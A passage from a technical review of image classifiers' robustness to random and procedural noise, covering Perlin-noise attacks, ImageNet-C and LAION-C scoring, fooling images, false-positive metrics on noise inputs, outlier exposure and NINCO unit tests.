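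Co and colleagues allowed each value to change by at most 16 brightness levels out of 255. Their random baseline moved every value up or down by exactly 16, choosing the direction at random. For a 224 × 224 colour image, this gives a change of length 24, the largest the limit permits. If a procedural pattern causes more errors than this baseline, the reason must be its structure, not its size.

A pattern's universal evasion rate is the share of images that a network gets wrong when the same pattern is added to all of them. On 5,000 ImageNet images, the median rate for the Inception v3 network was 27.0% for random noise, 49.1% for Gabor noise and 57.7% for Perlin noise. The most effective Perlin pattern reached 73.2%, compared with 27.9% for the most effective random one. The network got 22.3% of the images wrong without any noise, so random noise typically added about 5 percentage points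 of error and Perlin noise about 35.

Fawzi and colleagues estimate that noise in a direction drawn at random from all d dimensions must be √d times as long as the shortest harmful change. This estimate does not apply to Perlin noise, which covers only a small and unusual set of directions. Co and colleagues suspect that these directions match simple features in the networks' early layers, since networks trained on photographs learn filters that look like Gabor patches and blobs of colour.

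An attacker who can submit an image repeatedly does not need one pattern that works on everything. Co and colleagues therefore also counted the images for which at least one pattern caused an error, after trying 1,000 patterns of each procedural kind and 10,000 random ones:

| Network | Perlin | Gabor | Random | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 98.3% | 97.7% | 57.1% | 29.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.3% | 96.2% | 55.7% | 25.9% |
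| Inception v3 | 93.6% | 89.2% | 46.8% | 22.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 87.0% | 81.1% | 38.7% | 20.1% |
| The same, with ensemble adversarial training | 79.4% | 72.7% | 37.5% | 20.1% |

The last row is for a network fine-tuned on computed noise from several other networks. This training helped mainly against fine patterns, and coarse ones remained more effective. One Perlin pattern raised the error rate to 58.2% for the ordinary Inception-ResNet and to 45.9% for the adversarially trained version.

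Yan, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense*, added two more patterns. Simplex noise is related to Perlin noise but uses a different grid and has no visible preferred direction. Worley noise scatters points over the image and sets each pixel according to its distance from the nearest ones, producing a cell-like texture. When each pixel could change by at most about 12 brightness levels, Simplex noise produced error rates of 49% to 51% on Inception v3, and Worley noise 59% to 63%.

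Yan and colleagues conclude that Simplex and Worley noise both outperform Perlin noise, but their results support this more clearly for Worley noise. In a separate test of defences, Inception v3 misclassified only 27% of the images under Simplex noise, compared with 47% under Perlin noise and 67% to 68% under Worley noise. The two tests used pre-trained networks from different software frameworks, which may explain why their results for Simplex noise differ. If so, the ranking of noise patterns depends on which copy of the network is tested and is not very reliable.

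The defence test also shows that accuracy under Gaussian noise can be a poor guide to accuracy under other kinds of noise. On CIFAR-10, a conventional ResNet-56 was 91.8% accurate under Gaussian noise and 48.0% accurate under one version of Simplex noise, while an adversarially trained network was 87.2% and 86.2% accurate, respectively. These networks came ready-made from a benchmark collection, so they may have differed in more than their training, but architecture alone is unlikely to explain a 38-point difference under Simplex noise.

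On ImageNet, ensemble adversarial training increased accuracy from 53.4% to 64.7% under Perlin noise and from 32.3% to 55.9% under the denser Worley pattern. But it reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 74.1% under Gaussian noise. Simple filters that smooth the image before classification had no effect on ImageNet, although some worked well on CIFAR-10.

### Training on Perlin noise

In *Perlin Noise Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained EfficientNet-B0, a small ImageNet classifier, on images with Perlin noise added. When they trained it from scratch, its accuracy stayed below 60% even on clean images. Fine-tuning an already trained network worked better, and after two passes through the data it classified 71.0% of clean images and 67.6% of noisy ones correctly.

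In their attack test, this training raised accuracy under Perlin noise from 34.9% to 59.5%. It also raised accuracy under FGSM from 0% to 14.8%, but accuracy under PGD, a stronger attack that takes repeated steps, stayed at 0%.

Tang and colleagues then added Perlin noise to the inputs at test time, hoping to disrupt the computed noise. Accuracy under PGD rose to 22.7%. However, they had computed the attack on the network without this step, so the figure does not measure accuracy against an attacker who knew about the defence.

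They had more success with a network that had already undergone ensemble adversarial training. Fine-tuning it on Perlin noise raised its accuracy under Perlin noise from 20.6% to 73.6% and lowered its accuracy under PGD only from 73.5% to 72.9%. For an ImageNet network, 73% accuracy under PGD is very high, which suggests that the attack was weak. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that training on one kind of noise has to undo the benefit of training on another.

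On CIFAR-10, randomly chosen Perlin patterns fooled the network only 29.2% of the time, though patterns optimised for each image fooled it on 9,997 of 10,000 images. Tang and colleagues inferred that Perlin noise is not a universal attack on small images. Yan and colleagues' results make this doubtful, because their Simplex noise made ResNet-56 misclassify about half of the CIFAR-10 images. They reduced the pattern's spacing from 40 pixels to 4. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so a pattern designed for large photographs may look almost flat on them.

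### ImageNet-C and its two scores

If every research group chooses its own noise and its own scale, nobody can compare the results. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to fix the test in advance. They applied 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severities:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
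- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

The corruptions in ImageNet-C range from barely noticeable to so severe that the image is almost unrecognisable. The benchmark measures average performance on corruptions that occur in ordinary photographs, not performance on the worst change an attacker could find.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. If E_s is the network's error rate at severity s and A_s is AlexNet's, the corruption error is

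CE = (E_1 + E_2 + E_3 + E_4 + E_5) / (A_1 + A_2 + A_3 + A_4 + A_5)

The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

A network can get a low mCE simply by being more accurate on all images, with or without corruption. The relative version therefore first subtracts the error rates on clean images, E_0 and A_0:

relative CE = [(E_1 − E_0) + … + (E_5 − E_0)] / [(A_1 − A_0) + … + (A_5 − A_0)]

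Suppose the baseline's error rates at the five severities are 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80%, and a new network's are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60%. The sums are 300 and 200, so the corruption error is 67%, and the new network looks a third better. Now suppose the clean error rates are 30% for the baseline and 10% for the new network. Corruption then adds 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 points to both networks' error rates, so the relative corruption error is 150/150, or 100%. The new network is more accurate at every severity, but its accuracy drops by as much as the baseline's.

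Something very close to this happened between 2012 and the ResNets of 2015. Hendrycks and Dietterich report these figures for networks trained only on clean images:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

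ResNet-50 made far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more. The larger networks in the table improved on both scores. DenseNet-121 did better than ResNet-50 on corrupted images even though it was less accurate on clean ones.

The relative score also has a weakness. AlexNet gets 43.5% of clean images wrong, so its error rate can rise by at most 56.5 points, whereas ResNet-50's can rise by up to 76.1. Under very severe corruption, when both networks are close to guessing, the network that is more accurate on clean images will therefore have the worse relative score. An evaluation needs both scores and the clean error rate.

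The mCE is also a poor measure of robustness to noise, since only three of the 15 corruptions are noise. A training method that cut the corruption error for each of those three by 50 points and changed nothing else would lower the mCE by only 10 points. ResNet-50's corruption errors were 80% for Gaussian noise, 82% for shot noise and 83% for impulse noise, all somewhat worse than its average.

*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different processing pipelines for ImageNet-C. A small lead in a table or leaderboard compiled from several papers may therefore come from differences in how the images were prepared.

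Hendrycks and Dietterich also made a companion test, ImageNet-P, which changes images much less. For noise, the tester counts how often the predicted class for a slightly noisy image differs from the prediction for the clean one, whether or not either is correct. Adversarial logit pairing, a defence against computed noise that other researchers had already broken, still cut the rate of changed predictions by 41% on a smaller version of ImageNet-P. This case shows that a defence can make a network much steadier under ordinary changes and still fail against an attacker. Ford and colleagues treat a lack of improvement in random noise as a warning sign for a defence, but that sign may not appear in cases like this one.

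### Noise training and unfamiliar noise

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions, and to say so clearly if they do. They allow training on other distortions, including uniform noise. The rule matters because a network can learn a particular kind of noise without becoming robust to noise in general.

In *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos and colleagues (2018) found that networks outperformed people on the exact distortions they had been trained on but did very badly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, the black-and-white form of impulse noise, did not make a network robust to uniform noise, or vice versa. Hendrycks and Dietterich review older experiments in which fine-tuning on one type of blur was likewise not enough for the others.

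Rusak and colleagues (2020) were more successful in *A Simple Way to Make Neural Networks Robust against Diverse Image Corruptions*. They trained networks with Gaussian noise of carefully tuned strength, which also improved performance on ImageNet-C corruptions not used in training. Performance improved further when the noise came from a generator trained to cause as many errors as possible. When noise training fails to improve robustness to other corruptions, a poorly chosen noise level may thus be partly responsible, and testing a single σ cannot rule this out.

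Some researchers use noise training to learn about human vision. Jang and colleagues (2021) compared how networks and people recognise objects in visual noise, and found that noise-trained networks matched human behaviour and brain responses better than conventional networks did.

In June 2026, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, published an experiment in which the noise goes into the network instead of the image. Most of their tests used a small convolutional network and Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 grey-scale pictures of clothing. The method works as follows:

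1. Train a network in the usual way, then run clean and altered versions of the training images through it.
2. At one layer, record how the alteration changes the activations (the numbers that the layer passes on), and calculate which activations tend to change together.
3. Freeze the network up to that layer. Retrain the later layers on clean images while adding Gaussian noise to the activations, shaped so that it varies most in the directions in which the alteration moved them.

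For comparison, Preble and colleagues added unshaped noise with the same average variance, and also retrained a network without noise. They repeated each experiment ten times. On images with strong Gaussian noise (severity 4 of 5), mean accuracy was 82% with shaped noise, 62% with unshaped noise and 59% with none. For impulse noise, the figures were 82%, 69% and 57%. Since the total variance was the same, the gain over unshaped noise must come from the shape. However, accuracy on clean images was lower, and it fell further as the injected noise got stronger.

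Except in the transfer tests, the noise was shaped with the same kind and strength of alteration later used in the test. This gives the method information about the test in advance, much like training on an ImageNet-C corruption. When the alterations did not match, most of the benefit disappeared. Noise shaped by rotated or blurred images, for instance, gave little protection against other alterations. The clearest exception was Gaussian and impulse noise, each of which protected well against the other. Geirhos and colleagues had less success with salt-and-pepper and uniform noise, but on a much harder task and with a different training method.

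Training with noise shaped by Gaussian-noise images also helped against computed attacks. Preble and colleagues tested networks against AutoPGD, an automated version of PGD. At a high attack strength (ε = 0.18), a network trained this way was 33% accurate, compared with 25% for one trained with noise shaped by AutoPGD itself. At a low strength (ε = 0.04), the accuracies were 69% and 72%, respectively. This fits the link Ford and colleagues found between errors in random noise and the distance to the nearest error.

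As a defence against attacks, however, the method is weaker than adversarial training, which reached 74% under PGD with ε = 0.1, compared with 57% for shaped noise. Against weak and moderate attacks, shaped noise was generally no better than adding ordinary Gaussian noise to the images. Preble and colleagues present their method as a proof of concept. They also found some benefit with a small Transformer on CIFAR-10 images, but did not test whether the gains in that setting carry over between kinds of noise.

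### When the training data already contain the noise

ImageNet-C was designed for networks trained on clean images. Many current vision models are trained on billions of web images, including grainy, blurred and heavily compressed ones. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C are therefore no longer unfamiliar to such models. A high score may mean only that the model was trained on images with the same kind of noise.

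Three results support the claim that web image collections already contain pictures like those in ImageNet-C. Searching LAION, a large public collection of web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related concepts quickly turned up similar pictures. Models trained on web data also did much better on ImageNet-C than on LAION-C, a new set of images with six artificial distortions. Finally, the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a network's internal features, was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C.

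The search shows that noisy pictures are present in the training data, but not how much they contribute to a model's score. The accuracy comparison is harder to interpret because Li and colleagues chose distortion strengths that would reduce either people or a standard vision model to guessing at the highest level. LAION-C would be difficult at that level even if its distortions were familiar. A more direct test would be to train the same model with and without the noisy web pictures and compare the two versions on ImageNet-C.

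Even so, the argument changes how a noise test of a modern model should be interpreted. Accuracy under Gaussian noise measures how well a network trained on clean ImageNet photographs handles something new, but for a web-trained model it also reflects experience with noisy images. The source of the model's robustness hardly matters when the question is whether it will work with a cheap camera in poor light. It matters a great deal when the score is used to predict how the model will handle a kind of noise that nobody has tested.

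None of LAION-C's six distortions is random pixel noise, so it does not replace the noise part of ImageNet-C. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small photographs, and another redraws it in bent vertical lines. The others shift and discolour strips of the image, cover it with geometric shapes or stickers, or change the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. The task is also simpler, with 16 broad classes such as "dog" and "boat" instead of ImageNet-C's 1,000.

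Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds. The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, by a wide margin on stickers, shapes and the checkerboard. People were still ahead on the strongest version of the vertical lines. The comparison takes the best performer in each condition, which favours the models because there were more of them. The multimodal models they tested on a subset of the images, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, so the results do not show how today's systems would perform.

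LAION-C could lose its value in the same way as ImageNet-C. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large model on training images with the six distortions, its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, while its accuracy on undistorted images fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. They ask developers not to train on the benchmark, because doing so would raise a model's score without improving its accuracy on new distortions.

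## Experiments with pure-noise inputs

A pure-noise input belongs to none of the classes, so the tester has to choose how confident a prediction must be to count as a false positive. That choice alone can change the reported false-positive rate by a factor of several.

### Rubbish and fooling images

In one of the early tests, in 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues made 10,000 "rubbish" inputs for MNIST classifiers by drawing each of the 784 values from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They also made 1,000 similar inputs for a CIFAR-10 classifier. They counted an error whenever the classifier gave any class a probability above 0.5.

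| Classifier | Trained on | Errors on noise | Mean confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| The same, with a yes-or-no output per digit | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Linear softmax classifier | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | no errors |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The network with yes-or-no outputs could have produced ten negative outputs, but at least one was positive for 68% of the inputs. Every training image showed a digit, so the network was never trained to make all ten outputs negative at once. The RBF (radial basis function) network made no errors because its outputs are high only near learned points. Goodfellow and colleagues note that such units generalise poorly, and when they tried to build deeper networks of a similar kind, error rates on the training set were high.

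About two-thirds of the Gaussian pixel values in these inputs fall outside the valid brightness range of 0 to 1, so no camera could have produced the images. The out-of-range values don't fully explain the errors, since Hein and colleagues later found very high confidence on scaled noise images even after clipping pixel values to the valid range.

The errors were also spread unevenly across the classes. The maxout network labelled 45.3% of its MNIST false positives as 5 and none as 8, while the CIFAR-10 network labelled about half of its false positives as frogs and none as airplanes or ships. An overall rate is therefore a poor guide to the rate for any one class. In a two-class detector, the same unevenness could produce false positives on nearly every noise input or on almost none.

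An attacker who wants a particular class can start from noise and take one gradient step towards that class. On CIFAR-10, this worked 75.3% of the time on average. Airplanes were the hardest class, with a success rate of 24.7%, but the attacker can draw new noise after each failure and would need about four attempts on average.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, generated noise images that networks classified with high confidence, without using gradients. Their evolutionary algorithm started from random pixels and changed some of them at random. It kept a new image whenever the network's confidence in some class was higher than for any earlier image. With LeNet, the small MNIST network, fewer than 50 rounds produced, for each digit, an image of static that the network classified as that digit with 99.99% confidence. The method was less effective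 against AlexNet, trained on ImageNet. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.6%, although 45 classes had an image classified with at least 99% confidence.

Regular patterns worked much better on AlexNet. Nguyen and colleagues used a second generator, a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. AlexNet's median confidence reached 88.1% after only 5,000 rounds. Co and colleagues' Perlin patterns had a similar advantage over independent pixel noise, though they were added to real photographs.

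Some of these "fooling images" also fooled other networks. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet, a more accurate network, to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet. Averaging the confidence of three networks did not stop the algorithm from finding images with at least 90% confidence for 231 classes.

A search that keeps only the images that raise the classifier's confidence can show that false positives exist, but not how common they are. Testing on random noise can estimate how common they are, but will usually miss the rare inputs that a search can find.

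### How to count false positives on noise

The share of noise inputs that score above a fixed threshold, such as the 0.5 used by Goodfellow and colleagues, does not reflect how the network scores genuine images. If nearly all genuine images score above 0.99, noise that scores 0.8 counts as an error at the 0.5 threshold, but a user could raise the threshold to 0.95 and exclude that noise while rejecting very few genuine images.

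*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) compared classifiers' confidence on noise with their confidence on genuine images. It reported the mean confidence on noise and the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen genuine image gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image. The AUROC is 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

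| Classifier and noise | Mean confidence on noise | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Gaussian | 91% | 90% |
| MNIST, uniform | 83% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian | 77% | 97% |
| CIFAR-100, Gaussian | 77% | 88% |

The last two networks had the same mean confidence on noise but very different AUROCs, probably because the CIFAR-100 network was less confident on genuine images, so more of their confidence scores overlapped with those for noise. Mean confidence on noise does not measure this overlap.

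The CIFAR-100 figure may also be slightly too favorable. Hendrycks and Gimpel's published base rates imply that they used only genuine images that the network classified correctly. This excludes the misclassified images, about a fifth of the test set, on which the network's mean confidence was just 66%.

The mean confidence also doesn't show how confidence varies between images. The mean is 0.55 if a network gives every noise image a confidence of 0.55, but also if half the images get 0.1 and the other half get 1.0. At a threshold of 0.9, the false-positive rate is 0% in the first case and 50% in the second.

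The AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it averages over all thresholds while a working classifier uses only one. Consider two invented networks, each with an AUROC of 90%:

- Network A gives 90% of noise images a lower confidence than any genuine image, and the other 10% a higher confidence than any genuine image.
- Network B gives every noise image a higher confidence than the lowest tenth of genuine images, but a lower one than the rest.

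At the FPR95 threshold, the 5th percentile of confidence on genuine inputs, network A accepts 10% of the noise images and network B accepts 100%. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) reports a false-positive rate as high as B's on Gaussian noise for plain softmax confidence, and 0% for its own detector.

FPR95 is defined in more than one way. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats the outliers as the positive class and sets the threshold to catch 95% of them. Its FPR95 is the share of genuine images that the detector wrongly flags at that threshold. Under this definition, network A has an FPR95 of 100% and network B one of 10%, the reverse of the usual figures. Anyone who combines FPR95 values from several papers in one table first has to check which definition each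 paper uses.

A tester can also set the threshold at another percentile of genuine confidence, which changes the result a great deal. Suppose 10,000 noise images go through one network. At the threshold that accepts 95% of genuine inputs, 3,000 of the noise images pass (30%). At the 75th percentile, only 400 pass (4%), but this threshold also rejects three-quarters of the genuine inputs, which few users would accept. A comparison with a baseline network therefore needs the same percentile for both networks, calculated from each network's own confidence on genuine inputs.

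If none of 10,000 independent noise images passes, the 95% upper bound on the true pass rate is about 0.03%. This is the rate p at which the chance of seeing no passes, (1 − p)^10,000, is 5%. At that rate, a million noise inputs would produce about 300 false positives. The bound applies only to noise from the same generator, not to noise with a different brightness or texture.

### An extra class for noise

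The most direct remedy is a noise class. The designer adds one output to the network, labels noise samples with it and trains with cross-entropy as usual. At test time the classifier rejects any input for which the extra class gets the highest score. (IUPG uses an off-target class instead, which has no prototype of its own.)

It is easy to eliminate errors on a single kind of noise. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network that made no errors on Gaussian noise and classified clean digits as well as before. But the network still failed when they took one gradient-sign step from a Gaussian sample.

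Nguyen and colleagues tried to defend against the attack by retraining. They put their evolved images into an extra class, trained a new network, evolved new images against it, added those to the class and repeated the process. After 15 rounds on MNIST, the extra class made up a quarter of the training set, but evolution still produced unrecognisable images that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

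On ImageNet, a single round of retraining reduced the median confidence of newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the generator's patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the same type of generator into the extra class, even though it had never seen pictures like them, so it seems to have learned to recognise the generator's style. That helps against this generator but doesn't show that the network resists other kinds of unrecognisable image. The improvement also depended on giving the extra class 9,000 images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class.

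Fan and Yezzi (2018), in *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with a class of random noise, mainly to see whether it would improve accuracy on ordinary images. They used 12 selections of training images, added five noise images for every real one, and averaged 50 runs for each selection. Accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 cases, usually by less than two percentage points. The largest gain was from 60.5% to 65.1%. The networks classified few genuine test images as noise, at most about five in every 10,000.

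These results are sometimes only indirectly relevant to robustness. The test set contained no noise, so the experiment did not measure how many noise inputs the networks would have rejected. Fan and Yezzi also found that accuracy dropped when they mixed Gaussian noise of several brightnesses, spreads and textures in the noise class, and when they used plain single-colour images. These drops are a problem for any attempt to cover every kind of noise with one extra class.

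Other researchers fill the extra class with real images from outside the task. Abbasi and Gagné (2018), in *Out-distribution Training Confers Robustness to Deep Neural Networks*, used 10,000 pictures of printed letters as outliers for an MNIST network. The network then rejected 99.96% of the remaining letters, and its accuracy on digits fell only from 99.50% to 99.47%. For CIFAR-10 they used photographs from unrelated CIFAR-100 classes. That network rejected 95.4% of such photographs, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 90.5% to 88.6%. Because the training and test outliers came from the same collections, these rejection rates are probably higher than they would be for unfamiliar outliers.

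The extra class also caught some computed noise. When Abbasi and Gagné attacked the MNIST networks with FGSM images made on a separate network, the extra class reduced the share of images misread as the wrong digit from about 66% to 16%. It also reduced the share read correctly from 35% to 19%, because the network rejected most of the altered images. Whether this is an improvement depends on the application, because rejecting a readable digit is safer than misreading it, but someone still has to read it.

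Roos (2020), in *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, tested whether the kind of sample in the extra class matters. He first used a toy problem with three-pixel images. Uniform noise filled the three-dimensional space well, and a model trained with it assigned only small regions around the genuine examples to the two real classes.

He then trained MNIST networks with every combination of three kinds of sample in the extra class: uniform noise, averages of two different digits, and digits cut into tiles and shuffled. The comparison is well matched because the baseline networks had the same architecture, including an extra output that they never learned to use, and he trained 30 networks of each type.

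Networks trained with uniform noise alone resisted FGSM only slightly better than the baseline, so the toy result did not carry over to MNIST's 784 dimensions. There are 256^784 (about 10^1888) possible images of that size, so random samples almost never fall near a digit. A network can therefore learn to recognise noise without changing its boundaries close to the digits. Networks trained with averaged and shuffled digits made almost no wrong digit classifications, because they put nearly all the altered images into the extra class.

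The successful networks also rejected nearly every altered image once ε went above 0.1, although people could still easily read many of those digits. Roos computed the attacks on the baseline networks, so his results do not show how the others would hold up against an attacker who knew about the extra class. He left photographs and stronger attacks such as PGD for later work.

### Training for low confidence

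Outlier exposure keeps the original list of classes and trains the network to divide its confidence evenly on outliers. For one genuine image and one outlier, the loss that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich used for classifiers is

loss = −log p(correct class | genuine image) − (λ/K) · [log p(class 1 | outlier) + … + log p(class K | outlier)]

The second part is smallest when all K classes get the same probability. With ten classes, an even split gives 2.30 before multiplication by λ, while giving one class 0.91 and each of the others 0.01 gives 4.15. Hendrycks and his co-authors set λ to 0.5 for images and fine-tuned already trained networks for ten passes through the data. The outliers for the smaller image sets came from a large collection of web pictures, from which they had removed all CIFAR images.

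They then measured FPR95 in their reversed sense, the share of genuine images flagged by mistake at a threshold that catches 95% of the outliers. Averaged over several sets of unfamiliar images and ten training runs, the results were:

| Genuine images | Conventional training | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% |
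| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The test outliers differed from the training outliers, which makes this stronger evidence than Abbasi and Gagné's rejection rates. The SVHN network, for instance, got better at detecting emojis although its training outliers were natural images. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried using images distorted with noise as the training outliers, but the network quickly memorised the noise's statistical pattern and got no better at detecting anything new.

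Success on varied photographs seems to carry over to noise more easily than success on noise carries over to photographs. In *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 0.7% on Gaussian noise, 0.5% on Rademacher noise (in which each value takes one of two extremes at random) and 0.6% on random blobs, but 12.2% on photographs of textures.

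Those figures also show why noise results need their own table row. The paper's variant did slightly worse than ordinary outlier exposure on blobs, at 1.5%, but much better on textures, at 4.0%. Ranking the methods by their noise results would have favored the wrong one for textures. Easy noise sets also improve an average. If three of eight test sets are noise with a rate of 0% and the other five have a rate of 16%, the average is 10%.

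Training on photographs can help with noise but doesn't fully solve the problem. On another image task in the same comparison, ordinary outlier exposure still had an FPR95 of 12.1% on Gaussian noise and 17.1% on Rademacher noise. The variant reduced both to 0.7%.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019), Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues object to training on outliers because a detector becomes biased towards the particular outliers it learns from. They train a separate detector only on genuine images, using features from an early layer of the classifier. They use one set of outliers to choose the layer, but in their tests it made no difference which set they used. The failure of noise-distorted images in outlier exposure supports their concern, but the good results with varied web pictures suggest that diverse outliers can reduce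 the bias a lot.

Goodfellow and colleagues found a different gap when a single gradient step defeated a network that had learned to reject Gaussian noise. Hein and colleagues address this gap by including noise in training that an attack has adjusted to raise the network's confidence. Their method covers a small region around each noise sample instead of a single point, but its success on MNIST did not carry over to CIFAR-100.

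### Is plain noise too easy a test?

One could object that rejecting static is trivial. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values in a photograph but not in independent noise, so a detector could reject every image of static by measuring only this similarity, without using any information about the dogs, digits or other content of the training data. A false-positive rate of 0% on noise would then be very weak evidence that a detector is good, and the results on textures above support this objection.

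A newer set of photographs provides a good deal of evidence for the objection. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 categories, and checked by eye that none contained anything from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Their best detector passed the selection of simple synthetic tests they printed for it, but it accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seal photographs and 84% of the donut photographs. The classifier often took the seals for sea lions and the donuts for bagels.

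Alongside the photographs, Bitterwolf and colleagues published 17 synthetic "unit tests", each with 400 images that any good detector should reject. They include plain black, white and grey images, other single colours, and several kinds of noise. These tests turned out to be harder than they look. A detector fails a test if its FPR95, the false-positive rate when it accepts 95% of in-distribution images, exceeds 10%, or 40 of the 400 images. If it accepts none of the 400, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-positive rate is about 0.75%.

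The detectors in the study differ in how they score an input. Some use only the network's outputs, such as the softmax confidence. Others use the features in the last layer before the outputs. The Mahalanobis method, for example, measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training images in each class, allowing for how much the features normally vary. ViM combines features with the raw class scores. These are some of the false-positive rates for a Vision Transformer (ViT) and a modern convolutional network (ConvNext), both pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet:

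| Network and detector | Black | White | Grey | Single colours | Rademacher noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, confidence | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ViT, Mahalanobis | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ViT, ViM | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0.5% | 0% |
| ConvNext, confidence | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNext, Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.8% | 42.5% |
| ConvNext, ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.5% | 41.2% |

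The published column for the last test is labeled only "Rad", which most likely stands for Rademacher. Without the extra pre-training, the two feature-based detectors on ConvNext had a false-positive rate of 100% in all five columns.

The Mahalanobis method passed every test in the table with one network and failed four out of five with another. ConvNext with this method also did well on the NINCO photographs, so testing only on photographs would not have revealed the failures. The Mahalanobis method, a relative version of it and ViM each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of the study's 26 networks. The relative version was one of the few methods that fairly consistently outperformed plain confidence on photographs.

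Plain confidence was more reliable on these inputs, but it failed another test, apparently one with horizontal stripes, on both versions of ConvNext. The rate was 60.5% without the extra pre-training and 13.5% with it. Passing the unit tests also does not imply success on photographs. CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions, did well on the unit tests without further training but did worse than ordinary ImageNet classifiers on NINCO.

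The table also shows that success on one kind of simple input does not always carry over to another. ConvNext with ViM accepted 0.5% of single-colour images but 100% of black ones, even though black is a single colour. Averaging the two rates would give about 50% and hide this difference. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore keep the unit tests out of their averages and recommend reporting the number of failed tests separately. Black images also matter in practice because a broken or covered camera can produce them.

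Another advantage of testing with noise is that random pixels indisputably contain no object the network was trained to recognize. The usual test sets are meant to contain no ImageNet objects either, but Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 images from each and found that many did, including 59.5% of those from Places, 41.6% from SSB-hard and 25.6% from Textures. A network that correctly recognizes a scuba diver in an underwater scene from such a set gets a false positive, while a weaker network that misses the diver does not, so the better network can get the worse score.

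More recent benchmarks rely mainly on photographs. *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses SSB-hard and NINCO, from the widely used OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, as its outliers close to ImageNet. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses NINCO's main set of photographs and other collections of natural images. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) describes eight test sets, none of them pure noise. One is a sample of 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, where any noise is added to a real photograph.

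Testing on photographs is the right priority for a system that will mostly encounter unfamiliar objects, but it would not have exposed ConvNext's failure on black images. Checking for such failures takes little compute, because the 17 unit tests together contain 6,800 images, about a seventh as many as SSB-hard.

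## Experiments with content added to malware

Random changes tend to break a program, and labeling a broken malicious file benign is not an error. Realistic tests of malware classifiers therefore add content without changing the working part of the file.

### Feature space and problem space

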